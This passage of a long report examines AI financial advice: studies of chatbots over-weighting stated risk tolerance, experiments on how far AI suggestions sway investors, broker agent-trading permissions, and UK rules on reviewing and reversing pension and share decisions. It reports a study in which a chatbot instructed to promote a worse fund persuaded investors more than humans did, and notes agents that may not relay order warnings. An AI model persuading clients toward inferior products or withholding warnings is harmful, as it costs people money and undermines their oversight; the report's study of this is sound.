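The method is good enough to support these broad findings, because every model received the same client profiles and random variation could not produce a split of 206 to nine. The exact rate of agreement is less reliable. Each model received each profile only once, so some disagreements may be due to chance. The paper has not been peer reviewed. It also provides little evidence about risk capacity, since the profiles include income and dependents but not debts or any savings beyond the $200,000 to invest.

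Michael Anderson, one of its clients, is 28, has an aggressive risk tolerance and wants a house deposit in five years. In the prompt, the 90% portfolio has a worst historical loss of 50% and an expected return of 9% a year. A 50% loss would cut his $200,000 to $100,000, and recovering it at 9% a year would take about eight years. The 30% portfolio's worst loss was 16%, which would take a little over three years to recover at its expected return of 5.5% a year.

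On those figures the cautious portfolio looks right, but Michael earns $300,000 a year and has no dependents. If he could rebuild the deposit from his salary, or is happy to buy a house later, he can take more risk. An adviser would ask him about this, but the models couldn't because the prompt told them to recommend one portfolio and respond only in the required format.

### When the same person gives a different answer

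Relying on stated risk tolerance is a problem partly because people don't always give the same answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They chose from four answers, ranging from substantial risk to none, and 41% chose a different answer the second time.

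The researchers gave seven AI models the age, education, income, net worth and financial assets of each of 800 of these households. They asked what percentage of the financial assets should be in shares, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. Depending on the model, the recommendation moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, or by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

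The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reasons. In a second test, the researchers used answers that 171 people in Switzerland and Germany gave six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still changed by 11 to 18 points.

If the noise in an answer is unrelated to the person's real attitude, the correlation between repeated answers estimates how reliable one answer is. In the US survey, that correlation was 0.47. Age, income and the other facts in the profile already predict 21% of the variation in answers, so the weight to give a new answer, beyond what those facts predict, is (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. A client whose answer moves by one level on the questionnaire should therefore count as having moved by about a third of a level.

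By this standard, the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. That estimate assumes that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable reflects its rule for how risk attitude should affect a portfolio, and it depends on how much of the change in people's answers was noise. If a single answer had a much higher reliability of 0.8, six of the models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly meet the standard.

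Advice was least stable for younger clients, moving by an average of 20.4 points for those under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and their changes also moved the advice more, because the models limited how much older clients could hold in shares whatever their answers.

The prompts did not state a time horizon or a need for cash, so the models had less information than an adviser with a full client file. This probably made them rely more on the risk answer. The prompts did give age and wealth, but the models sometimes did not use them. In a related test with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for each of 100 clients who answered 0, regardless of age or wealth.

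Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that the risk answer was unreliable. The warning made most models' recommendations steadier, but it also raised the average recommended holding in shares from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk. This overrides the wishes of any client who meant her answer.

Asking the client worked much better. In a test with 200 of the households, the new answer was always one level away from the old one, and the adviser asked whether the change was deliberate or a mistake. The recommendation moved by 33.5 points on average without the question, but by only 1.9 points when the client said the new answer was a mistake. When the client confirmed the change, the models responded to it in full. However, the researchers supplied the question and scripted clear replies, so the test does not show that a chatbot would ask unprompted or that a real client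 would know the answer.

### Why sound average advice can be wrong for one client

These findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Choukhmane and colleagues mainly compare the advice with what people already do, and someone with all their savings in cash would probably gain from almost any sensible diversified portfolio. *One Size Fits None* examines which facts determine the portfolio, and Bakshi and colleagues compare two recommendations for the same person. Advice can easily do well on the first comparison and poorly on the others.

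Averages also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose one client should have 40% in shares and another 80%, and a model recommends 60% to both. The average recommendation matches the correct average of 60%, but neither portfolio suits the client.

A model that relies on stated risk tolerance will do well for clients whose tolerance and capacity agree, such as a 30-year-old with a secure job who doesn't mind losses. It will do worst when tolerance and capacity conflict, as they do for the woman of 58. None of these studies measures how many people are in her position, which would be the most useful figure for deciding who needs a reviewer. A reviewer with little time could start by comparing each client's stated risk tolerance with the loss their plan could survive, and look closely at cases where the two are far apart.

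The newest models in these studies are those that Bakshi and colleagues tested between 9 and 11 October 2026.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with checks on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra |
| *One Size Fits None* | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 |
| *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* | GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) |

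None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the models in the tax tests. Newer models seem to use more of a client's facts when the prompt includes them all, but the October results suggest that they still rely heavily on one questionnaire answer when facts are missing. Most clients leave a lot out of the messages they write themselves.

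## What changes when an idea is acted on

Suppose the woman of 58 asks the chatbot for ways to pay off her mortgage early, and one of its five suggestions is to cash in her old pension, which holds £28,000. Reading the suggestion only takes her a few seconds. If she cashes it in, £7,000 is tax-free but the other £21,000 counts as income for that year, so she pays at least £4,200 in tax at the 20% basic rate. She also gives up any guaranteed income that came with the pension. Under UK rules, the amount that can go into her current pension with tax relief normally falls to £10,000 a year.

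If she changed her mind a month later, she would recover little of this. Other steps bind people through contracts and deadlines. People who fix a mortgage rate usually face a charge if they repay early. People who transfer a pension may have 30 days to cancel, but the old scheme does not always have to take the money back. Switching funds inside a pension is much easier to undo. If she moved £114,000 from shares to cash and switched back a week later, she would owe no tax, but she would miss a gain of £3,420 if shares rose 3% that week.

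Executing a plan can therefore cost much more than exploring it, which is a good reason to put the check just before execution. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, suggests that an investment firm could let its staff use AI for research and ideas but forbid them to trade on the output without meaningful human review. This approach works best if people can set a bad idea aside once they have seen it, but experiments suggest that they can do so only partly.

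### How suggestions carry over into decisions

A chatbot's first list of options already narrows what a person considers. If it gives a woman five ways to pay off her mortgage early but doesn't mention keeping to her current payment schedule, she may never consider doing that. A reviewer who sees only the option she picked may not notice the omission either.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI's suggestion moves people who have already made their own choice. The participants were 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, using a table of past returns and risk grades. They then saw an AI-recommended portfolio next to their own and chose again.

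Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a portfolio by GPT-4 Turbo with 60% in products graded high or very high risk. The other half saw one by GPT-4o with 20% in those products. Both models worked from the same product table, and neither tailored its portfolio to the reader.

The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale, with the cautious recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. On average, the two groups' final portfolios would have been 1 apart if everyone had copied the recommendation and 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They were 0.37 apart (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed into people's final choices. The share was between 28% and 40% for measures such as expected return and holdings in each risk grade. For a gap of 40 percentage points in recommended high-risk holdings, that is a difference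 of roughly 11 to 16 points in the final portfolios.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. The amount of risk participants took depended partly on which model's portfolio they saw, but the researchers detected no difference between the two groups in return relative to risk.

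Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. The share that passed through was 41% with this explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so explanations may still make a difference.

When asked to compare their original portfolio with the AI's, 27% of participants believed that theirs had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. The researchers calculated that only 3% were right. Those who were wrong changed their portfolios as much as other people did, but less of the change was towards the AI's recommendation. A client's resistance to an AI's advice is therefore weak evidence that the client has found something wrong with it.

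The experiment used models from spring 2024 and put no one's real savings at stake. Participants could earn a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (roughly $20 at most), depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation up to age 60. People might be more careful with their actual pensions, which would reduce the 37%. But everyone in the experiment had written down an allocation before seeing the AI's. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot has no earlier choice to keep, and may follow its advice more closely.

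### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Unlike the Korean participants, those in the online experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) faced a choice with a single right answer. They set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose virtual funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower management fee at the end. For any given payment, one fund always leaves the investor with more money, whatever the index does, even though the fees look like a trade-off. Economists call the other fund dominated.

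The final value is (x − β) × (1 − α) × G. Here x is the regular payment, β is the commission on each purchase, α is the share of the final value that the provider keeps as its management fee, and G depends only on the index. Because G is the same for both funds, the investor needs to compare only the first two factors.

In an invented example, provider A charges £1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while provider B charges £2 and 5%. For someone who pays in £50 a month, B is better, because A gives (50 − 1) × 0.90 = £44.10 per payment before growth and B gives (50 − 2) × 0.95 = £45.60. For someone who pays in £10 a month, A is better, giving £8.10 compared with £7.60 from B. The two are equal at £20 a month.

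Some participants chose without advice. Others could consult a GPT-5 mini chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. In one version, the chatbot appeared to come from the participant's bank, with a disclosure that the bank had a financial interest. Another group got advice from other participants, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they had to promote.

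The figures below are changes in the share of investors who chose the better fund, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Adviser promotes the better fund | Adviser promotes the dominated fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot, compared with no advice | +23.6 | −29.3 |
| Bank's chatbot, compared with a human lay adviser | +9.9 | −13.6 |

Changing the chatbot's instructions moved the share of correct choices by about 53 percentage points. Telling investors that the bank had an interest did not detectably change the chatbot's influence. This is worrying for client review because disclosure is supposed to prompt clients to check more carefully.

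The researchers told the chatbot to push bad funds, so the experiment shows what could happen if a provider did the same. It does not suggest that ordinary chatbots do this. The comparison with people is not quite equal, because a human adviser may feel uneasy about recommending the worse fund and give up the commission, whereas a chatbot follows its instructions. But people were also less effective at promoting the better fund, which unease cannot explain, so the chatbot probably argued more persuasively. In a smaller exploratory test, participants who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but did not match it.

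Greubel and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often, although the chatbot wrote longer replies. Its conversations scored much higher for persuasiveness, and those scores accounted for a considerable part of the gap. However, GPT-5 mini did the scoring, and a model may well give higher scores to its own text.

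### Advice that sounds like an expert's

People also judge advice by how it sounds. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to rate advice on personal finance decisions, such as high-stakes choices with uncertain outcomes. They took advice written by an AI and rewrote it in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each participant rated four pieces of advice. Some saw correct source labels, some saw wrong ones, and some saw none.

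Style changed how people rated the message and how safe they thought the advice was, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. When participants later ranked all three styles for a new case, they liked the planner's style most, even without a label.

These effects were modest. Style, label and type of decision together explained about 10% to 15% of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Participants were also rating advice for someone else's situation, so Kapadia and colleagues measured stated intentions rather than behavior. Still, an AI can write in a planner's style at no extra cost, so a client can't infer from careful, professional prose that a planner has seen the plan.

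### How AI agents remove the pause

If the woman has only a chatbot, she has to carry out the plan herself. She finds the provider's website, logs in, looks for the transfer form and copies the details across. This is tedious, but it gives her time to reconsider and the provider a chance to ask whether she knows about the guarantee. The influence seen in the experiments above would have to last through an afternoon of paperwork to affect what she does.

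Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes how an AI agent can place a customer's trades at one US broker. The customer connects a system such as ChatGPT or Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. She might then ask for 20% of her portfolio in one stock and 80% in another. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists functions that let the agent look up her holdings, fetch current prices, simulate the orders and place them. The transaction can now follow her question within seconds, in the same conversation.

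Before the agent places an order, it runs a simulation that returns warnings about the order. The customer may see those warnings only if the agent passes them on. A person filling in a broker's own form would see them on the page.

Few decisions in a household plan are worth less after a day's wait. The woman has five years to decide how to clear her mortgage, and a week's review would use very little of that time. Still, there is a serious argument for removing the pause. Debevoise's lawyers point out that a trading opportunity may disappear before a person can review and approve it, especially when other investors use AI to find the same one. Delay can also hurt households, for instance when someone keeps putting off a pension contribution and loses years of growth.

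### What brokers and AI companies allow in late 2026

Products differ mainly in how many transactions one confirmation covers. The companies set out their terms in OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* and Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*. Robinhood (2026) also announced a credit card that agents can use. The details on Webull come from *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* (2026) by Finder, which earns money from some of the brokers it features.

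| Product | What the AI can do | What the client confirms | Limits and ways to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances in ChatGPT | Read linked accounts and suggest plans | Nothing, since it cannot trade or move money | Client can disconnect the accounts |
| Interactive Brokers | Draft orders | Every order | Client decides what the AI can access |
| Webull | Prepare and place orders | Every order, after a preview | Caps on order size and value, a list of allowed investments, a read-only mode |
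| Robinhood, trading | Place orders | Each trade, unless the client turns this off | Separate account, one-tap disconnection |
| Robinhood, credit card | Buy goods and services | Each purchase, but only if the client opts in | Spending limit, deletion of the virtual card |
| Public | Carry out standing instructions to trade and move money | The instructions, once | Client can pause or end the agent |

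ChatGPT's own finance service, available only in the US, helps users explore financial decisions but does not carry them out. It cannot change retirement contributions or file taxes, and OpenAI tells users to consult a qualified professional before making decisions with legal, tax or investment consequences. Customers can also connect ChatGPT to a broker. It can draft orders at Interactive Brokers, where they wait in a separate tab until the client submits them, and it can place orders itself at Robinhood. What a chatbot can do with someone's money therefore depends on the connection they have set up, which they may have forgotten by the time they ask a casual question months later.

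By default, Robinhood asks for approval before each trade, but it warns in its support pages that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Finder reports that agents at moomoo, another broker, can also either wait for approval on every trade or execute trades automatically. Robinhood plans to let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule, which would make trade-by-trade approval harder to keep up.

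A separate account protects a Robinhood customer whether or not she reads anything. If she puts $5,000 in it, the agent cannot trade with the rest of her savings, although it can read the balances and transactions in all her Robinhood accounts. A spending limit on the card works the same way. Both limit the cost of a mistake, but neither makes the $5,000 investment suitable for her.

Public requires the least attention from the client. She describes what she wants in ordinary language, the AI turns it into one or more confirmation screens, and she approves them. After that, Public neither alerts her before a transaction nor waits for her to confirm it. In one of Public's examples, the client's instruction is to sell half of her bitcoin and move the cash to a savings account if the price drops more than 10% in a day. If the instruction stays active and this happens twice, she is left with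 a quarter of her original holding. Each sale could also create a tax bill. She agreed to all of this, but perhaps months earlier and without working out what would happen after a second fall.

Stopping an agent does not undo the trades it has already made. Robinhood's agents can cancel an order that is still open. Disconnecting the agent prevents further trades but leaves the customer holding whatever the agent bought. The brokerage Public states that nobody can cancel or reverse a transaction once it has executed. The customer can sell the investment at whatever price the market then offers.

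For now, these brokers' agents deal mainly in shares, options and cryptocurrency, which people can usually sell again within minutes. None of the products in the table would transfer the woman's UK pension or take her tax-free cash. She would still have to arrange those steps, which are the hardest in her plan to reverse, with a provider herself. These limits are reassuring, but they reflect what companies have built so far, and Robinhood's and Webull's services are only months old.

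### Whether a client's click is a review

A confirmation screen catches some mistakes. If the client asked for 50 shares and the order is for 500, or the agent picked the wrong company, she can see the error and refuse the order. Such mistakes are probably common enough to make the extra tap worthwhile.

The screen is much less useful for judging whether the trade is a good idea. Debevoise's lawyers say an investment professional reviewing AI advice should check its facts against primary sources, evaluate the advice independently, and stop if they don't understand how the AI reached its conclusion. A client approving an order on her phone usually does none of this. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, investors were given the fees for both funds but still chose the worse one far more often when a chatbot recommended it.

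The brokers' terms nevertheless treat the client's click as sufficient approval. Public tells clients that its tool does not account for their goals or risk aversion, and that they alone are responsible for deciding whether each transaction suits them. Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs. So no one at the broker assesses suitability, and the AI may not do so either. If the client assumes that one of them has, her approval adds very little.

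The layout of the screen may also matter. Participants in the Korean experiment started with a column of zeros and had to type in a percentage for every product they wanted. They kept a lot of their original portfolios. On a confirmation screen, the AI's order is already filled in and a single tap accepts it, while any other choice takes more work. Choi and colleagues' 37% may therefore understate how closely people follow an agent's orders, although their experiment did not compare the two layouts.

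Repetition makes careful checking harder still. An agent that adjusts ten holdings once a week would need 520 approvals a year. Nearly all would be routine, and most people would soon stop reading them. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. A client could reasonably prefer Mills's observer role and carefully approve one set of limits, as long as those limits cover the risks that could seriously hurt her.

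A click is better understood as consent. It shows that the client agreed to the transaction, in case she later disputes it, and gives her a last chance to refuse. It is closer to a review when the screen shows the consequences as well as the order. If the screen for the £28,000 pension gave only the amount and the destination account, it would be accurate, but she could confirm the transaction without learning about the £4,200 in tax or the guarantee.

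## Which decisions justify a qualified reviewer

A qualified reviewer is worth paying for when the harm they are likely to prevent exceeds the cost of involving them. Most household decisions don't meet this test, and a short calculation helps identify the few that clearly do.

### The cost test

The calculation uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the plan contains a material error, meaning one that would change what a competent adviser recommended.
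- d is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error.
- H is the harm if the client carries out the flawed plan.
- r is the share of that harm she can recover afterwards.
- f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound plan.
- M is the harm from spoiling it.
- C is the reviewer's fee plus the cost of the delay.

Without a review, a flawed plan costs the client (1 − r) × H after she has recovered what she can. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors therefore saves p × d × (1 − r) × H per plan on average. The client pays C whether or not there was anything to find. The reviewer will also sometimes damage a sound plan, for example by talking a client out of a good investment, at an average cost of (1 − p) × f × M. Review pays when

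p × d × (1 − r) × H > C + (1 − p) × f × M

In this example, where all the figures are invented, a mistake in a decision would cost £50,000 and the client could recover 20% of that. One plan in ten has a material error, and the reviewer catches 60% of them. The reviewer also spoils 5% of sound plans, at a cost of £4,000 each, and the fee and delay come to £800.

The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 × £50,000 = £2,400. The expected cost is £800 + 0.90 × 0.05 × £4,000 = £980. Review leaves the client £1,420 better off on average, although nine clients in ten pay for a check on a plan that was already sound.

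Nobody knows the true values, so the break-even points are more useful than the £1,420 estimate. With the other figures unchanged, review is still worth its cost if the reviewer catches only about 25% of errors, or if only about 4% of plans contain one. It is no longer worth its cost if the harm the client cannot recover falls below about £16,300. The error rates from tests of AI systems cannot simply be used as p, because they count mistakes in particular tasks, and some of those mistakes would cost a household very little.

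Suppose the chatbot makes a £200 mistake in a monthly budget, and the client recovers half of it by spending less the next month. The expected saving from a review is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 × £200 = £6. Even if every budget contained this mistake and the reviewer always caught it, the client would be paying £800 for a review that saved at most £200.

A right to cancel helps only clients who discover the mistake in time, so r depends on how many do. If clients could get all their money back for 30 days, but only one in five noticed the problem within that period, r would be 0.20, not 1. Many errors in retirement plans go unnoticed for years.

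The test also counts every pound equally. A £40,000 loss to one household with £190,000 can do far more harm than an £800 loss to each of fifty households. This is why people insure their homes even though, on average, they pay in more than they get back. The same reasoning can justify a review that costs slightly more than it saves on average.

### Which decisions can be undone, and until when

UK cancellation rights depend on the product and how it is bought. The FCA's *COBS 15 Cancellation*, a chapter of its rulebook, gives consumers 30 days to cancel an annuity, a pension transfer or a new personal pension. They usually have 14 days to cancel a fund bought in person after a recommendation. Someone who buys the same fund through an app normally has no right to cancel, because the rules exempt distance contracts whose price moves with the market.

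Even a client who buys a fund in person may have no right to cancel if her only recommendation came from a chatbot. The right doesn't apply when the firm can reasonably assume that no one doing investment business in the UK recommended the fund, and a general-purpose AI probably doesn't count as doing such business.

**Taxable sales.** A large sale of shares is easier to reverse than it looks. Under a rule in the UK tax authority's manual (HMRC, *CG51560*), someone who sells shares and buys the same ones back within 30 days is normally taxed as if she had sold the new shares. Suppose she sells shares for £50,000 that cost her £20,000, then buys them back ten days later for £51,000. Her £30,000 gain becomes a £1,000 loss. Her holding keeps its original cost, so the gain is only postponed, and she has paid £1,000 more for the shares than she sold them for.

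The 30-day deadline for buying back is strict. In HMRC's examples, Miss A sells on 1 July and buys back on 31 July, which is just in time, but Mrs C sells on 28 February and buys back on 31 March, one day too late. Buying back some of the shares undoes only that part of the sale. In HMRC's *HS284 Shares and Capital Gains Tax (2026)* (2026), Mr Schneider sells 4,000 shares and buys back 500 within the 30 days, so the rule covers only those 500. The rule applies to shares and fund units, so it would not help someone who had sold a rental flat.

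**Pension transfers.** The savings app Moneybox warns on its help page *Can I cancel my pension transfer?* that a client who cancels may have to move the pension elsewhere if the old scheme refuses to take the money back. According to Virgin Money's *Can I cancel a pension transfer?*, the customer gets back whatever the transferred sum is now worth, which may be less than the amount the provider received. Providers can also replace part of the cancellation period with at least 14 days to withdraw before the contract is signed, which may leave the client fewer than 30 days to cancel afterwards.

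A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income based on salary and length of service, while a defined contribution pension is a pot of invested money. The FCA's *Considering a defined benefit pension transfer* (2020) warns that a transfer out of a defined benefit scheme cannot be reversed. The FCA and the Pensions Regulator believe most people should stay in these schemes, so a chatbot's recommendation to leave one is unusually likely to be wrong.

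Whether advice is worth its fee can depend on p, the share of recommended transfers that are mistakes. Suppose full advice costs £3,000 and a bad transfer would cost £15,000, none of it recoverable, with the other invented figures as before. Advice then saves £900 on average if p is 10%, which is less than the fee, and £5,400 if p is 60%, which is more. People who consider a transfer may have better reasons to leave than most members, so p could be lower than the regulators' general view suggests.

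**Taking tax-free cash** is harder to undo than the transfer itself. HMRC's *Newsletter 173* (2025) explains that the tax effects of cancelling a transfer disappear if FCA rules gave the client the right to cancel. Those rules give no such right for tax-free lump sums. Once the provider has paid a lump sum, the payment permanently uses up part of the client's lifetime allowance for tax-free cash, even if she returns the money. HMRC's *Newsletter 174* (2025) confirms that this remains true when she cancels a transfer that included the lump sum.

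Putting the money back can make things worse. *Take your pension as a guaranteed income*, from MoneyHelper, the UK's free public guidance service, warns that people who take tax-free cash and pay it back into a pension to get more tax relief usually owe 55% of the lump sum. If the woman of 58 took £38,000 for her mortgage, changed her mind and was charged under this rule, she would owe £20,900.

**Annuities.** An annuity turns pension savings into a guaranteed income, either for life or for a fixed number of years. The buyer can usually cancel only within the first 30 days. In MoneyHelper's example, £100,000 buys £5,000 a year at 5% and £6,000 at 6%. A buyer who accepts 5% when another provider would have paid 6% loses £20,000 over 20 years. On the invented figures, that loss is enough to justify an £800 check, although she might find the better rate herself with MoneyHelper's free comparison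 tool.

A reviewer would also ask about the buyer's health, because conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure often raise the annuity rate, and about any plans to keep paying into a pension. A fixed-term annuity, unlike a lifetime annuity, cuts the limit on pension contributions from the usual £60,000 to £10,000, as cashing in a pension does.

| Decision | What the client can undo, and until when | Whether a qualified review usually pays |
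|---|---|---|
| Monthly budget | Nearly everything, from the next month | No |
| Diversified fund purchase | She can sell at any time, at the market price | Rarely, unless the sum is a large part of her savings or she needs it soon |
| Large taxable sale | For shares and funds, much of the tax, by buying back within 30 days. A property sale is normally final | Yes, before the sale |
| Pension transfer | 30 days to cancel, but the old scheme may refuse the money | Yes if the pension has a guarantee, less clearly if it is an ordinary pot |
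| Annuity | Usually 30 days, then nothing | Yes for a large pot, after using the free guidance |
| Benefit claim | Most mistakes on the form, though a late claim can lose money for good | Yes, because expert help can be free |
| Business structure | The owner can change it later, with legal and tax costs | Yes once profits are substantial or there is a second owner |

The fund purchase is the hardest to classify because the harm, H, depends on the market. The woman's plan put £38,000 more in shares than she could safely hold. If shares halved, she would lose £19,000 of that excess. If the chance of this happening before she retires were one in five, the average harm would be £3,800, even before allowing for gains in other years. On averages alone, that would not justify an £800 review. But a £19,000 loss might force her to work longer, so she could still reasonably pay for one.

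Benefit claims show how much C matters. UK claimants normally have a month to ask the government to reconsider a decision, and it backdates late claims only for limited periods. The sums may be small, but low-income households need them badly. MoneyHelper directs people to free, confidential benefits advice, and a free review is worth an hour of the claimant's time even if it has only a modest chance of catching an error.

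How hard it is to change a business structure later depends on the country and the choice. For example, an AI model first suggested S corporation status to Danielle Harrison, and a US company that gives up that status must generally wait five years before electing it again.

### When the reviewer should come in

The best time for a review is after the client has gathered the facts and settled on one option, but before she takes the first step she cannot reverse. If the review happens earlier, she may pay for an hour spent on options she is about to drop. Once she has taken that step, the reviewer may only be able to explain what went wrong. The FCA's *Advising on pension transfers* (2021) sets out professional advice in a similar order: information gathering, research and analysis, then suitability.

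In the retirement plan, the woman can raise her contributions by 3% of salary without a reviewer, because she can lower them again. Transferring the old pension is the first step she may be unable to reverse, so the review should come just before it. Taking the tax-free cash is also irreversible, so it needs its own check in five years, which can be shorter if little has changed.

She should also avoid hurrying the provider. Under the FCA's rules, a client who joins a self-invested personal pension can lose the right to cancel if she asks the provider to complete everything immediately and both sides then do so.

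If a fact changes after the review, the reviewer should check the plan again. Defined benefit transfers have a deadline that can prompt this. MoneyHelper says the scheme's quoted transfer value usually lasts three months, after which the client must request a new one. If the value has changed and the client needed advice, the adviser will usually have to check that the recommendation still holds. A change in the client's health or job, or in the tax rules, could matter just as much, but there is no similar deadline to prompt a new check.

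Sometimes it is better to talk to an adviser earlier. MoneyHelper suggests finding one before asking for the transfer value, because the three-month guarantee on that value may otherwise run out during the search, and the scheme can charge for a second quote within a year. An early conversation also makes sense when the client doesn't know which facts matter, such as when choosing a business structure, or has seen only a chatbot's list of options, which may leave out a better one.

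An early conversation with a qualified reviewer can be short, and the reviewer doesn't need to approve anything. The client uses it to find out what to ask the pension provider and which options to compare. The client can then do most of the work with the AI and pay for a proper review at the end.

### People who cannot afford an adviser

An £800 review may be good value and still be more than some people can afford. If a rule required one before anyone could act on an AI's plan, some people would leave their money where it was. They would avoid the AI's mistakes but lose the benefit of its good advice, and the cost test above doesn't count that loss.

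Suppose that carrying out an unreviewed plan is worth £5,000 more on average than doing nothing, after allowing for errors (this figure is also invented). Each client who has the review gains £1,420, and each client who gives up and does nothing loses £5,000. Compulsory review then does more harm than good if more than about 22% of clients give up.

The UK faced this trade-off at the end of 2012, when it banned commission on most retail investment products and raised the qualifications advisers needed. According to Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap*, many people think these reforms improved advice, but they also raised costs, and many firms turned to wealthier clients who could justify the fees. In 2024, seven million adults had at least £10,000 to invest, held all of it in cash and received no regulated advice, according to FCA figures in LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support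 to make informed decisions about their money’*.

The objection is strongest for decisions where doing nothing is costly. Someone with £30,000 in a current account and no plans to spend it could lose a lot if she leaves it there for years because she never hires an adviser, and Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation suggests that AI advice would often improve on what she does now. The objection is much weaker for transfers out of a defined benefit pension. Most people do best by staying in the scheme, so a client who stays because she can't afford advice has probably lost nothing.

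There are also cheaper kinds of help. The table shows the main ones available to UK savers, including one that starts in 2027.

| Help | Price | What the client gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoneyHelper and its Pension Wise appointments | Free | An explanation of her options | No recommendation about what she should do |
| Targeted support | Set by the firm, which must show that any charge is fair value | A suggestion designed for people in a similar position | Does not review her own plan |
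| Abridged advice on a defined benefit transfer | May be less than full advice | A warning if the transfer is unsuitable | Cannot recommend going ahead |
| One-off regulated advice | Often thousands of pounds for a defined benefit transfer | A personal recommendation, with a right to complain if it is poor | The fee |
| Limited scope advice, from 2 June 2027 | Set by the firm | A personal recommendation on one need | Does not cover the rest of her finances |

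Free guidance can be the best choice even if it catches far fewer errors than a paid review. Suppose it catches 10% of errors and spoils no plans. When the unrecoverable harm is £10,000, guidance saves £100 on average, while the £800 review saves £600 and costs £980. When the harm is £40,000, guidance saves £400 and the paid review saves £1,420 after costs. Free guidance from Pension Wise is open to people aged 50 or over with a defined contribution pension, and to some younger people who are retiring through ill health or have inherited a pension.

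Targeted support began on 6 April 2026. It lets authorised banks, pension providers and other firms make one-off recommendations to groups with a shared need, according to *Targeted support*, a note by the law firm CMS. A provider might suggest a particular fund to customers in their fifties who hold most of their pension in cash. That could help the woman of 58, but the suggestion might ignore the £38,000 she wants at 63. A&O Shearman's *Cheat Sheet* (2026) states that firms must justify any charge. LBC reported in December 2026 that 19 firms had permission to offer the service.

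In *The FCA’s new targeted support regime risks further confusion for consumers*, Bowles expects firms to limit what they offer because the line between a suggestion and advice is unclear, and he thinks the advice gap will reappear in another form. It is too early to tell whether he is right.

Limited scope advice comes closer to the affordable one-off check that many households need. An adviser will be able to make a personal recommendation on one question, such as how to invest a lump sum, without a full review of the client's finances. This should save time and money, but a pension recommendation made without considering the client's mortgage could repeat one of the chatbot's mistakes. Firms must still decide which facts are relevant, and a good firm would ask about the mortgage.

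COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that more than 200,000 consumers could use limited scope advice or cheaper forms of ongoing advice, far fewer than the seven million with idle cash. Rachel Vahey of the investment platform AJ Bell, quoted in Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*, doubts that less paperwork will make poorer clients profitable, since advisers will still be liable for their mistakes. Brian Byrnes of Moneybox says in UA.News' *UK regulator to simplify financial advice rules from 2027* that people who can't get advice are turning to general-purpose AI.

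Some of the most valuable checks are free. The woman of 58 can ask her old provider whether her pension has a guaranteed annuity rate, or look through the paperwork for terms like "with-profits", "section 226 policy" or "guarantee". If she finds one, she has a specific reason to pay for advice before transferring.

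## Where the law requires an expert and where it allows automation

UK law requires anyone who wants to exchange guaranteed, defined benefit pension rights worth more than £30,000 for a pot of invested money to consult an authorised adviser first. In 2006, Illinois required some mortgage applicants to take their loan offers to a counsellor. Robo-advisers, by contrast, are allowed to invest for thousands of clients without a person reviewing each case.

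These arrangements are useful evidence on human review because they involve real money and lasted long enough for researchers and auditors to measure the results, though they were not designed for AI-generated plans.

### The UK advice rule

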